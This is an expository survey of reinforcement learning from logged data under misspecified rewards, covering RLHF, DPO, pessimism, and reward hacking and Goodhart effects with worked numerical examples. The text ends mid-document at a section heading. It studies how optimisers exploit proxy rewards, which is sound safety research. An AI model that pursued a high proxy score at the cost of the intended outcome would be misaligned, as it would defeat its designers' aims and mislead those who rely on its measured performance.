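# Optimising AI systems against a misspecified objective using historical data

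## The specified objective, the intended objective and the logged data

Many AI systems learn by maximising a score. Their designers want a particular outcome, such as patients recovering or users getting helpful answers, but can seldom measure it in full, so they train the system on a substitute that a computer can calculate. The *intended reward*, which research papers often call the true reward, is what the designers want maximised. The *specified reward*, or proxy, is what the training procedure maximises. *Misspecification* is a difference between the two that more data of the same kind does not remove.

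Training often relies on historical records as well, because a hospital cannot let a half-trained program experiment on patients and an AI company cannot pay people to judge every sentence its model produces. These records show how earlier decisions turned out, and those decisions followed the habits of the people who made them. A system that maximises its score will usually depart from these habits and move towards situations with few records, where nobody has compared the specified reward with the intended one.

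### States, actions and logged data

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with such training, describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy's *return* is the total reward it accumulates on average. Later rewards are usually discounted, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value, where γ is between 0 and 1.

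Language models fit this description except that no reward is given, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the new state is the old text with the token appended. Developers have to build the reward from data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that much of the theory simplifies further by treating the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action.

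For tasks with many steps it helps to know where a policy spends its time. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the *occupancy measure* μ(s, a), the share of time, discounted over the future, that a policy spends in state s taking action a. The return (rescaled by 1 − γ) is then a weighted average of rewards:

J(π) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

An error in the reward R at a given state and action affects a policy's return only if the policy takes that action in that state, and it can dominate the return of a policy that does so constantly.

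In *online* learning, the policy repeatedly acts and changes in response to the outcomes. In *offline* learning, the designers train the policy on a fixed set of records, the *logged data*, and it acts in the world only after training ends. The *logging policy* is whatever produced the records, perhaps a group of doctors or an earlier version of the software. Papers also call it the behaviour, base or reference policy, depending on its role. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) also describes a middle arrangement, in which the algorithm reuses old experience while collecting more. Many algorithms that do well under that arrangement fail when they can't collect new experience.

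A theorem in the same tutorial quantifies the effect of the missing experience. Suppose the records give the correct action for every state they contain, and a policy trained to imitate those actions errs with probability ε on states of that kind. Over a task of H steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If an expert also labels the states that the new policy itself reaches, and the policy attains the same error rate on those, the bound grows only as Hε. With ε at 0.001 and H at 100, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring a constant factor. The first bound is larger because a single mistake can carry the policy into unfamiliar states, where the low error rate no longer applies and the policy may keep making mistakes until the task ends.

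*Coverage* is how well the logged data include the situations and actions that a candidate policy would produce. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that complete coverage, meaning plenty of samples of every state and action, would let a designer learn how every policy performs, but that it is usually unrealistic and unnecessary. Finding one good policy requires records only of the part of the task that policy would reach. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) measure coverage by taking the ratio of the candidate policy's probability for an action to the logging policy's probability, and averaging it over the candidate's own actions. A policy identical to the logging policy scores 1, and one that always takes an action the logging policy took one time in a hundred scores 100. In the theory,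 the number of records needed to judge a policy rises with this score.

### Estimation error, missing coverage and misspecification

Suppose a hospital trains a treatment policy on its own records. It scores each case by whether the patient went home within a week, but it wants patients to be healthy a year later. If only twelve patients in the records received a certain drug, their discharge rate is an unreliable estimate of the rate among many patients given that drug. The difference between the two rates is *estimation error*. It typically shrinks with the square root of the number of patients given the drug, so a hundred times as many patients would reduce it about tenfold.

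If no doctor at the hospital ever prescribed a particular drug, the records have *missing coverage*. Another decade of records from the same doctors would not help; somebody has to try the drug or bring in data from a place that uses it. Even unlimited records on every drug would not fix misspecification. The hospital would know each drug's discharge rate exactly but could still rank the drugs wrongly, because patients who go home early are not necessarily well a year later.

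These distinctions are easier to draw for a hospital than for a reward that a neural network has learned. Such a reward can be accurate on the kinds of response that people judged and badly wrong on other kinds. The optimiser cannot distinguish this error from misspecification, although collecting judgements of the missing kinds would correct it. Huang and colleagues concentrate on this case. They treat *overoptimisation*, which means continuing to optimise the specified reward after the intended reward has begun to fall, as a counterfactual problem, because the records do not show how people would have judged the responses that the model has become more likely to produce. They argue that the problem arises mostly because the usual algorithms use the records inefficiently, rather than because the records contain too little information, since *pessimism*, which means scoring a policy by a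 cautious estimate that marks down what the data cover poorly, can get more out of the same records.

Their argument assumes that the preferences in the data come from the reward that matters. Laidlaw and colleagues start from the opposite problem, in which systems can interact with a simulator without limit but the reward is wrong. They note that too little coverage limits offline learning, whereas their own difficulty is the reward function. A system that learns from historical data to maximise a misspecified reward has both problems, and there is no general reason why solving one should help with the other.

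### Rewards written by hand and rewards learned from comparisons

Designers write some specified rewards by hand, and *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes how they usually do it. The true measure of success is often sparse, such as 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so an algorithm that rarely succeeds by chance has little to learn from. Experts therefore train the system on a denser reward instead, adjusting it by ad hoc trial and error until the system learns faster and does better on the true measure.

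A hand-written reward can be quite sensible and still be wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues study a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate a larger number of human drivers. The intended reward is a low total commuting time for all vehicles, and a designer might specify average speed instead. While people drive as they normally do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a definition: a specified reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the intended reward over the states and actions of a base policy. *Reward hacking* has occurred when optimising such a proxy leaves the intended reward lower than it was under the base policy. (Without the first condition, a reward that had nothing to do with the designers' aims would count as "hacked" whenever it led to bad behaviour.)

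In mathematics and programming, designers can often use a program to check answers. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward based on these checks is less noisy than human opinion but usually captures a narrow notion of quality that ignores helpfulness, safety and tone.

For those qualities, developers mostly rely on comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one or grade an answer on a scale. In one record from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries, a person asked who the South African president is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, and the person preferred that answer. The record doesn't show whether they preferred it for the name or for the careful manner. A reward model is a specified reward learned from many such judgements, without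 the reasons behind them.

The standard link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that people choose between two responses with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If one response has a reward of 0.8 and the other 0.5, people pick the better one about 57% of the time. Equal rewards give an even split, and a large difference makes the choice nearly certain. Developers fit a reward model by choosing the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. This is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the person chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected.

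The formula depends only on differences in reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding to the reward a quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy under the paper's penalised objective. This ambiguity is harmless, but the assumption that all annotators share one reward is more worrying. Liu and colleagues note that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the fitted reward. Collecting more choices from the same mix of annotators would not remove the bias.

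### Two ways of training on comparisons

The older method has two stages and goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to find a policy with a high learned reward, subject to a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀, which is normally the language model as it stood before this stage:

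maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. During the second stage, the model continually generates new responses. In the standard version, the fixed reward model scores these responses and no person judges them. All the evidence about the intended reward is therefore historical, even though the procedure can look like online learning.

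KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between two policies' probabilities. For a single prompt or state it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a)).

The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself where KL uses its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a)² / π₀(a) − 1.

Huang and colleagues include a factor of one half in their definition of χ². In the form given here, χ² plus 1 equals their coverage coefficient. Both divergences are zero when the policies agree, but they treat rare behaviour differently. When a policy moves from making an action 10 times as likely as before to making it 100 times as likely, the log-ratio doubles, from 2.3 to 4.6, while the ratio grows tenfold. This is why the choice of penalty affects what anyone can guarantee about the result. In tasks with many steps, one can also apply either formula to occupancy measures, so that the penalty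 depends on the states a policy reaches as well as its choices within them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, dispenses with the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the penalised objective, whose exact solution is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for the reward gives

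r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Any policy thus corresponds to an implicit reward, the one for which it would be the best policy. Z(x) is impractical to compute for a language model, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and so drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference:

L(π) = −E log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) )

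E is now the average over the logged comparisons. Minimising the loss raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The adjustment is largest for pairs where the implicit reward of the rejected response most exceeds that of the chosen one. The model does not need to generate any responses during training, so DPO is fully offline.

Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as optimising the same objective as two-stage RLHF. That holds if the policy can represent any set of probabilities, but a network with a limited number of parameters cannot. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO chooses the reward that best fits the preferences from those the network can express, weighting each pair of responses by how often it occurs in the data. When the network cannot express the true reward, the reward DPO chooses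 depends on which pairs people happened to compare.

Their example has three responses worth 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable number, θ, that gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At the start θ is 0, so all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Nearly all the comparisons are between the response worth 2 and the response worth 1. DPO raises θ to fit them, but this also makes the response worth 3 less likely, and the average reward drops below 2. The proof covers the case of a large β, where the policy stays close to its starting point. Two-stage RLHF, given the true reward, cannot lower the average. DPO can therefore introduce its own misspecification even with unlimited comparisons in these proportions that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, though a different mix of pairs might prevent this.

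### A worked example with four actions

A small example that can be checked by hand illustrates much of the subject. It has one state and four possible actions, which appear in the log in the proportions shown. The last column has a single number changed.

| Action | Share of the log | Intended reward | Specified reward | Specified reward, changed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
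| B | 39% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 1% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0% | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The logging policy earns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.39 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.612 in intended reward. The specified reward looks accurate on the log. It is exact for A, off by 0.1 for B and off by 1 for C, but because C is rare, the average absolute error is only 0.039 + 0.01 = 0.049. The correlation between the two rewards is about 0.69, so the specified reward is a proxy by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues.

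Action C has the highest specified reward of any action in the log. A policy that always takes C has a specified reward of 1.0 and an intended reward of 0, which is a plain case of reward hacking. *Regret* is the intended reward lost relative to the best policy under comparison. Always taking B would earn 0.8, so the regret is 0.8, about sixteen times the average error. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this pattern an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, and trace it mainly to the shift in behaviour that optimisation causes. A low enough error does guarantee low regret, but they prove that at any fixed level of error there are realistic data distributions on which the mismatch can occur. The error that matters is the one at the action the optimiser selects, not the average over the log, because the optimiser selects for high specified rewards,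 including those that are high by mistake.

More records of the same kind would not help here. C appears about ten times in a log of 1,000 entries and about 10,000 times in a log of a million. If each entry records the specified reward, the larger log only provides more evidence that C scores 1.0.

If the designers instead allow only common actions, say those that make up at least a tenth of the log, they rule out C. B has a higher specified reward than A, 0.7 against 0.5, and always taking B earns an intended reward of 0.8, compared with 0.612 for the logging policy. B is also more common in the log than C, so always taking it diverges less from the logging policy. Its KL divergence is 0.94 and its chi-squared divergence is 1.56, compared with 4.61 and 99 for always taking C.

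If A's specified reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and everything else stays the same, the restriction still rules out C but now favours A. Always taking A earns an intended reward of 0.5, which is less than the designers had before optimising. A has the most records, so neither thin coverage nor estimation error can be to blame. The error is in the reward specified for a common action, so a rule against rare actions offers no protection.

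The changed reward is a poor one, with an average error of 0.289 on the log and a correlation of −0.98 with the intended reward. Laidlaw and colleagues would therefore not call it a proxy or describe its failure as reward hacking. Anyone who knew the intended rewards would reject it. But designers usually use a specified reward because they cannot measure the intended one, in which case they cannot compute the correlation either.

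The log holds no evidence about D. D's value might be 1 or 0, and no amount of further data from the same logging policy would settle which, so somebody has to try D or judge it. Training methods treat D differently. A KL or chi-squared penalty relative to this logging policy excludes D, since any probability placed on it makes the divergence infinite. This is a sound precaution if D is harmful, but if D is the best action available, excluding it illustrates Levine and colleagues' warning that rewards absent from the data may be impossible to discover. With language models, however, the reference model gives nearly every response some small probability, so a finite penalty lets the new policy move towards responses that no rater has seen. A reward model will score each of these responses, whether or not the score is right.

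## Proofs about optimising a wrong objective

If the designers know exactly how the environment responds to every action and can calculate any policy's return under the specified reward, estimation error and missing coverage disappear, and any remaining harm comes from the reward itself. Proofs about this case differ mainly in what they assume about the optimiser. Some assume it can reach any policy, while others follow the path a particular method takes.

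### When a specified reward is safe to optimise

Two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies, in the terminology of Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_specified(π′) > J_specified(π) and J_intended(π′) < J_intended(π).

Otherwise the rewards are *unhackable*, and switching to a policy with a higher specified return can never lower the intended return. This test is stricter than the correlation-based definition of reward hacking, because a single misranked pair of policies anywhere in the set makes two rewards hackable, whether or not training would ever encounter it. Skalse and colleagues chose this cautious test because nobody can reliably predict which policies a training run will pass through.

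Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. The intended reward is one point per room. If the designers reward only the attic and bedroom, the rewards are unhackable, because any choice of rooms with a higher specified reward has at least as high an intended reward. If they reward only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but has a lower intended reward (1 against 2). Rewarding all rooms equally when their values differ can also be safe or unsafe. One point per room is unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the specified reward favours cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen alone.

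The safe cases depend on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. If it can also clean a room with some probability, a specified reward that counts only the attic and bedroom becomes hackable. A policy that cleans only the attic, half the time, has specified and intended returns of 0.5. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a specified return of 0 and an intended return of 1. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders.

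Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies includes some policy and all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities, two rewards are unhackable on that set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by its occupancy measure, so a small shift in that measure changes each return at a rate that depends only on the direction of the shift. Unless the two returns rise and fall together in every direction, or one of them never changes, some shift raises the specified return and lowers the intended one. Restricting the optimiser to policies that are nearly optimal for the specified reward, or to nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help, because both sets still allow small adjustments in every direction.

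With a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, a reward can be unhackable without being equivalent to the intended reward. To find such a reward, one can alter the intended reward gradually until two policies tie, just before they would swap places in the ranking. The altered reward is unhackable because it ties these policies without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only keep the order of the policies, reverse it or make them all equal. Designers would also need to know the intended reward to find the tie, so the theorem doesn't give them a practical way to construct an unhackable reward.

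A neural network can usually adjust its probabilities by tiny amounts, so the negative result is the relevant one during training. Choosing between a few finished policies, however, is a finite problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for a repaired reward, and proves under its assumptions that the repaired and intended rewards do not rank them in opposite orders. This guarantee is much weaker than unhackability over every policy the network could represent, but it covers the comparison a developer makes before replacing one policy with another.

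Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability may be too strict. An excellent policy that scores badly counts against a reward, even if training would never find that policy. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A reward can therefore be hackable without a given training run going wrong. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend that developers validate the resulting policy before deploying it.

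Even with a correct reward, optimisation can go wrong if the designers have to estimate the environment from logged data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to an estimated environment and the real one, and proves that in large sets of policies, some pair is almost always ranked in opposite orders in the two environments. Even restricting the policies to a finite set does not rule out such reversals in general. However, the paper derives a planning horizon within which any reversal stays below a chosen size.

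### Rewards that omit something valuable

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes conditions under which an optimiser must make a harmful change, which is a stronger result than proving that such a change exists. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, but the specified reward covers only some of them. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can be at the same time. Once the optimiser has used up the resources, it can raise a rewarded attribute only by lowering something else, and lowering an attribute that the reward omits does not reduce its reward. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

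They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the specified reward covers only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards those two, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system finishes at about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which is less than it started with.

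The floor at zero limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if moving the world in any direction eventually makes it infeasible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be closed and bounded.) Diminishing returns and some technical requirements are enough to satisfy the second condition.

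An example with two attributes, a and b, shows why diminishing returns matter. Suppose a + b cannot exceed 0, and the specified reward covers only a. If the total value is simply a + b, moving resources from b to a leaves it at 0, however long the optimiser continues. If the value is instead −e^(−a) − e^(−b), it is −2 when both attributes are 0, about −20 when a is 3 and b is −3, and about −22,000 when a is 10 and b is −10. This happens because each further gain in a adds less value, while each further loss in b reduces the value by more. Unlimited loss is an idealisation, since in practice attributes have minimum values and optimisation ends. The reversal in the recommendation example can occur even with these limits.

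One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. The specified reward, if suitably chosen, then rises only when the total value does. This is hard to arrange when the designers cannot list what they left out. Another remedy is to let people revise the reward at regular intervals. If the optimiser might waste resources arbitrarily, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once. If it does not waste them, rewarding the attributes that currently bring the most value per unit of resource guarantees an improvement for a while, after which people must choose again. To do so, they must look at the state the system has produced, which a fixed set of old records does not contain.

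### Why the intended reward rises and then falls

In the recommendation example, value rises before it falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically for any environment with finitely many states and actions. Each policy has an occupancy measure, which is a list of numbers, one for each state and action, so it is a point in space. Together these points fill a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A reward is also a list of this kind, and it defines a direction in the same space. A policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

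Steepest ascent moves the policy's point in whichever available direction increases the specified return fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the specified reward (strictly, of the part of it parallel to the polytope). If the intended reward is less than 90 degrees from this direction, the intended return rises too. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it must turn to follow the face, and the new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the intended reward, in which case the intended return falls.

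The turn occurs even in a triangle with corners at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). Let the specified direction be (2,1) and the intended direction be (1,2), so that at a point (x, y) the specified return is 2x + y and the intended return is x + 2y. Steepest ascent on the specified return starts at (0,0) and follows the direction (2,1) until it meets the sloping side at (2/3,1/3), then runs along that side to (1,0).

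| Point | Specified return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (2/3,1/3) | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 1 |

Both rewards favour a large x + y, but the optimised reward gives more weight to x and the intended reward gives more weight to y. The sum x + y reaches its maximum of 1 on the sloping side. Once the optimiser reaches that side, it can gain only by increasing x and reducing y, which always lowers the intended return.

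The policy at (1,0) is still better than the one at (0,0), so this is overoptimisation without reward hacking. But if the logging policy starts at (0,1), the best corner for the intended reward, steepest ascent moves straight down the sloping side and halves the intended return from 2 to 1. Optimising a misspecified objective could therefore reduce the intended return more when the historical data comes from skilled people who produced good records.

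### Stopping before the fall

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time, provided the designers can put an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Let φ be the angle between the next step and the specified reward. Each unit of distance then adds ‖R‖ cos φ to the specified return, where ‖R‖ is the length of the specified reward's direction. The intended reward is at most φ + θ away from the step. If φ + θ is no more than 90 degrees, the step cannot lower the intended return. This condition is equivalent to cos φ ≥ sin θ, so the optimiser should stop before the first step for which

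(gain in specified return) / (distance moved) < ‖R‖ sin θ.

Below this threshold, at least one reward within the angle θ would get worse. Along a path of steepest ascent the ratio on the left never increases, so waiting for it to recover would be pointless. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem and its corollary have it right.)

In the triangle, the angle between the rewards is 36.9 degrees. The threshold is the product of its sine, 0.6, and ‖R‖, which is √5 or about 2.24, giving 1.34. The first leg of the path gains 1.67 over a distance of 0.745, a ratio of 2.24, which is above the threshold, so the optimiser should take it. The second leg gains 0.33 over 0.471, a ratio of 0.71, which is below it, so the optimiser should stop at (2/3,1/3), where the intended return is highest.

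If the intended direction had been (3,1), the same limit on the angle would have stopped the optimiser at the same point, with an intended return of 2.33. Continuing to (1,0) would have raised it to 3. The rule guards against losses under every reward within the angle, so it gives up gains that would have been possible under most of them. Too small a limit is worse. Designers who assumed 15 degrees would have a threshold of 0.58 and would let the optimiser continue to (1,0).

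In 2023 Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the intended return falls in small simulated environments. These were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, some with a cliff to avoid, branching trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. They blended a random intended reward with a second random reward in different proportions to make a series of specified rewards. Optimising these harder eventually lowered the intended return in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. That percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often real ones fail. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but using it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses were smaller when the angle between the specified and intended rewards was small.

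Knowing the angle between the specified and intended rewards is the harder problem. In comments on a blog post by the research team, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that the theory assumes the specified reward approximates the intended one. If a specified value is within ε of the intended value everywhere, optimising it loses at most 2ε of intended value, because the error can overstate the chosen option by ε and understate the best one by ε. In familiar failures, Wentworth argued, the approximation breaks down outside a limited range of situations. His example was a bounty on dead snakes, which worked as a measure of pest control until people began farming snakes. One of the researchers replied that their angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, so two rewards can look close on the behaviour people have observed and still be far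 apart. That answers the mathematical objection, but it means logged data alone cannot supply the limit the rule needs.

### Errors that do no harm

Another commenter doubted that language-model training resembles steepest ascent through a polytope. Developers usually train these models with *policy gradient* methods, which make responses more likely when they score above the policy's current average. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified version with one prompt, a finite list of responses and exact gradients. Each response has a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If the responses share no features, the logit of a response y changes at the rate

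π(y) × (r(y) − average reward under π).

A rare response therefore gains probability slowly even when its reward is high. In the four-action example from the previous section, the logging policy takes B 39% of the time and C 1% of the time, and its average specified reward is 0.583. B's logit initially grows at 0.39 × 0.117 = 0.046 and C's at 0.01 × 0.417 = 0.004, about eleven times more slowly. The policy moves towards B at first, and its intended reward rises. With unlimited training, the policy would still end up at C, which has the highest specified reward.

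Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on this process. An error is usually harmless if the response's specified reward is below the starting average, because the response will not gain probability. The main exception is a response that is actually the best one. An error on a very improbable response is also harmless for a time, but the guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. Suppose the feature vectors have length 1 and the error is 1. For one unit of training time, the policy is guaranteed to stay within 0.01 (in total variation distance) of the one that correct rewards would produce if the response's initial probability is below about one in a million. For two units, the limit is about one in 24 billion. In practice, higher initial probabilities may also be safe.

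Some reward errors speed up learning. Suppose the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.1% for the best response and 10% for the mediocre one. The mediocre response's logit initially grows 89 times as fast as the best response's. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response and then stalls, because nearly everything it produces earns about the average reward. If the designers wrongly give the mediocre response a reward of −1, the policy moves directly towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best response's initial probability shrinks. The result assumes that the two responses have unrelated features. If they are similar, learning the mediocre response does not necessarily slow progress towards the best one.

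The helpful reward in this example is hackable. Always giving the mediocre response earns −1 in specified reward and 0.8 in intended reward, while giving the best response 10% of the time and a bad one otherwise earns −0.8 in both. The rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, yet training on the wrong reward reaches a good policy sooner. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues still holds, but it concerns all the policies an optimiser might reach, and this training run never involves a choice between these two. The same mechanism can also stall training if a bad response starts out common and has a middling specified reward, even though the best response still scores highest.

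Shang and colleagues looked for this stalling in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit of half a point for each could leave the model satisfying only the easy one, whereas an all-or-nothing reward could teach it to satisfy both. In some other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

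They also tried to use the classification to choose between reward models. The standard test counts how often a reward model scores a rejected response above the preferred one. Their revised test ignores such mistakes when every rejected response scores below the language model's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as a stand-in for the intended reward. The revised test usually predicted improvement better than the standard test, but its correlation with the actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to mistakes on improbable responses did not consistently improve the predictions, although those mistakes are harmless according to the theory.

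## Proofs about methods that distrust what the data do not cover

Most proofs about offline learning methods assume that the recorded rewards are correct and that the only difficulty is a shortage of records. Designers also apply these methods to logs with misspecified rewards, where only some of the proofs' conclusions hold.

### Why plain maximisation favours overestimated actions

Suppose a hospital has given one drug to 10,000 patients, and it worked for 70% of them. The hospital has also tried twenty other drugs on four patients each, and each of these really works for only half of patients. An algorithm that picks the drug with the highest recorded success rate will almost certainly choose one of the twenty. Each has a 5 in 16 chance of helping at least three of its four patients, which would give it a recorded rate of 75% or more, and the chance that at least one does so is above 99.9%.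 The reward is correct here, and so is the estimate for the main drug. The algorithm errs because it picks the highest estimate, and with four patients per drug a high estimate is mostly luck.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) distinguishes two sources of error in learning a policy from a log. *Spurious correlation* occurs when an inferior choice did well in the log by chance, which misleads the learned policy. *Intrinsic uncertainty* arises when the log contains too little about what the best policy would do. In tasks with many steps, errors also spread backwards. An algorithm estimates the value of an early action partly from its estimates for the states that follow, so an estimate that is too high by chance late in the task raises the estimated value of every action that leads there.

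### How pessimism works

Algorithms that can collect new experience often add a bonus to the estimated value of actions they have rarely tried. If the action turns out badly, they have at least learned something. An offline algorithm never finds out, so, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, pessimistic methods subtract a penalty where the online ones would add a bonus. Jin and colleagues' version, *pessimistic value iteration*, estimates the value of action a in state s at step h as

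Q̂ₕ(s, a) = r̂ₕ(s, a) + P̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁(s, a) − Γₕ(s, a).

The first term is the estimated immediate reward, the second is the average estimated value of the next state, and Γ is the penalty. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, setting each state's value to the highest Q̂ among its actions. In tasks with a manageable number of states and actions, the penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is how many times the log records that action in that state.

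With a penalty of 2/√n, the hospital's main drug scores 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68. A drug with four patients loses 1 point, so it scores 0 even with a perfect record, and the algorithm picks the main drug. Penalties carry back to earlier treatments, just as errors do. If a common first treatment leads to a condition for which every follow-up treatment has only four records, the first treatment also loses about a point.

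The guarantee depends on the penalties being large enough. With high probability, every estimate must lie within Γ of the correct value. For outcomes between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows that 2/√n is too small for a given drug with a probability of at most 0.07%, and too small for any of the twenty-one with a probability of at most about 1.4%. When all the penalties are large enough, the action a that the algorithm chooses compares with any other action b as follows:

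value of a ≥ score of a ≥ score of b ≥ value of b − 2Γ(b)

The first inequality holds because a score never exceeds the true value, and the second because the algorithm chose action a. The third holds because the estimate for b is at most Γ(b) too low, and the penalty subtracts another Γ(b). The algorithm therefore loses at most 2Γ(b) by not choosing b, however uncertain the other actions are. If b is the main drug, the loss is at most 0.04. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022) notes that without pessimism, the bound depends on the largest uncertainty among all the actions. That is 1 here, so the bound would be worthless.

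For tasks with many steps, *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the corresponding result:

regret ≤ Σ 2γᵗ E[Γ(sₜ, aₜ)]

The expectation runs over the states and actions that the best policy would visit. Thin records elsewhere don't matter.

### What the guarantee assumes about coverage and rewards

This bound shrinks to zero as the log grows only if the log covers the best policy. The usual condition, *single-policy concentrability*, is that the best policy visits each state-action pair at most *C* times as often as the logging process does, for some fixed, finite *C*. Even if *C* is large, the logging process must sometimes produce every state-action pair that the best policy visits.

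Jin and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't need this condition and holds for any log, although it becomes uninformative if the best policy depends on unrecorded actions. They also prove that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can improve on theirs in the worst case by more than factors related to the number of features and the length of the task. Pessimism can remove the loss caused by spurious correlation, but some loss from intrinsic uncertainty is unavoidable.

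They do assume what they call *compliance*, which means that the recorded rewards and next states come from the same decision process in which the policy will operate. This restricts the rewards far more than the actions. Whoever collected the data could have changed their habits from day to day, or even chosen actions adversarially. If the log records a specified reward, the proof still works, but it guarantees a policy that is close to the best by that reward.

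Adding the reward errors to the comparison between a and b shows what this leaves out. The loss of intended reward from choosing a is at most

2Γ(b) + (amount by which the specified reward overstates a) + (amount by which it understates b).

More records reduce only the first term.

### How a larger log can make the result worse

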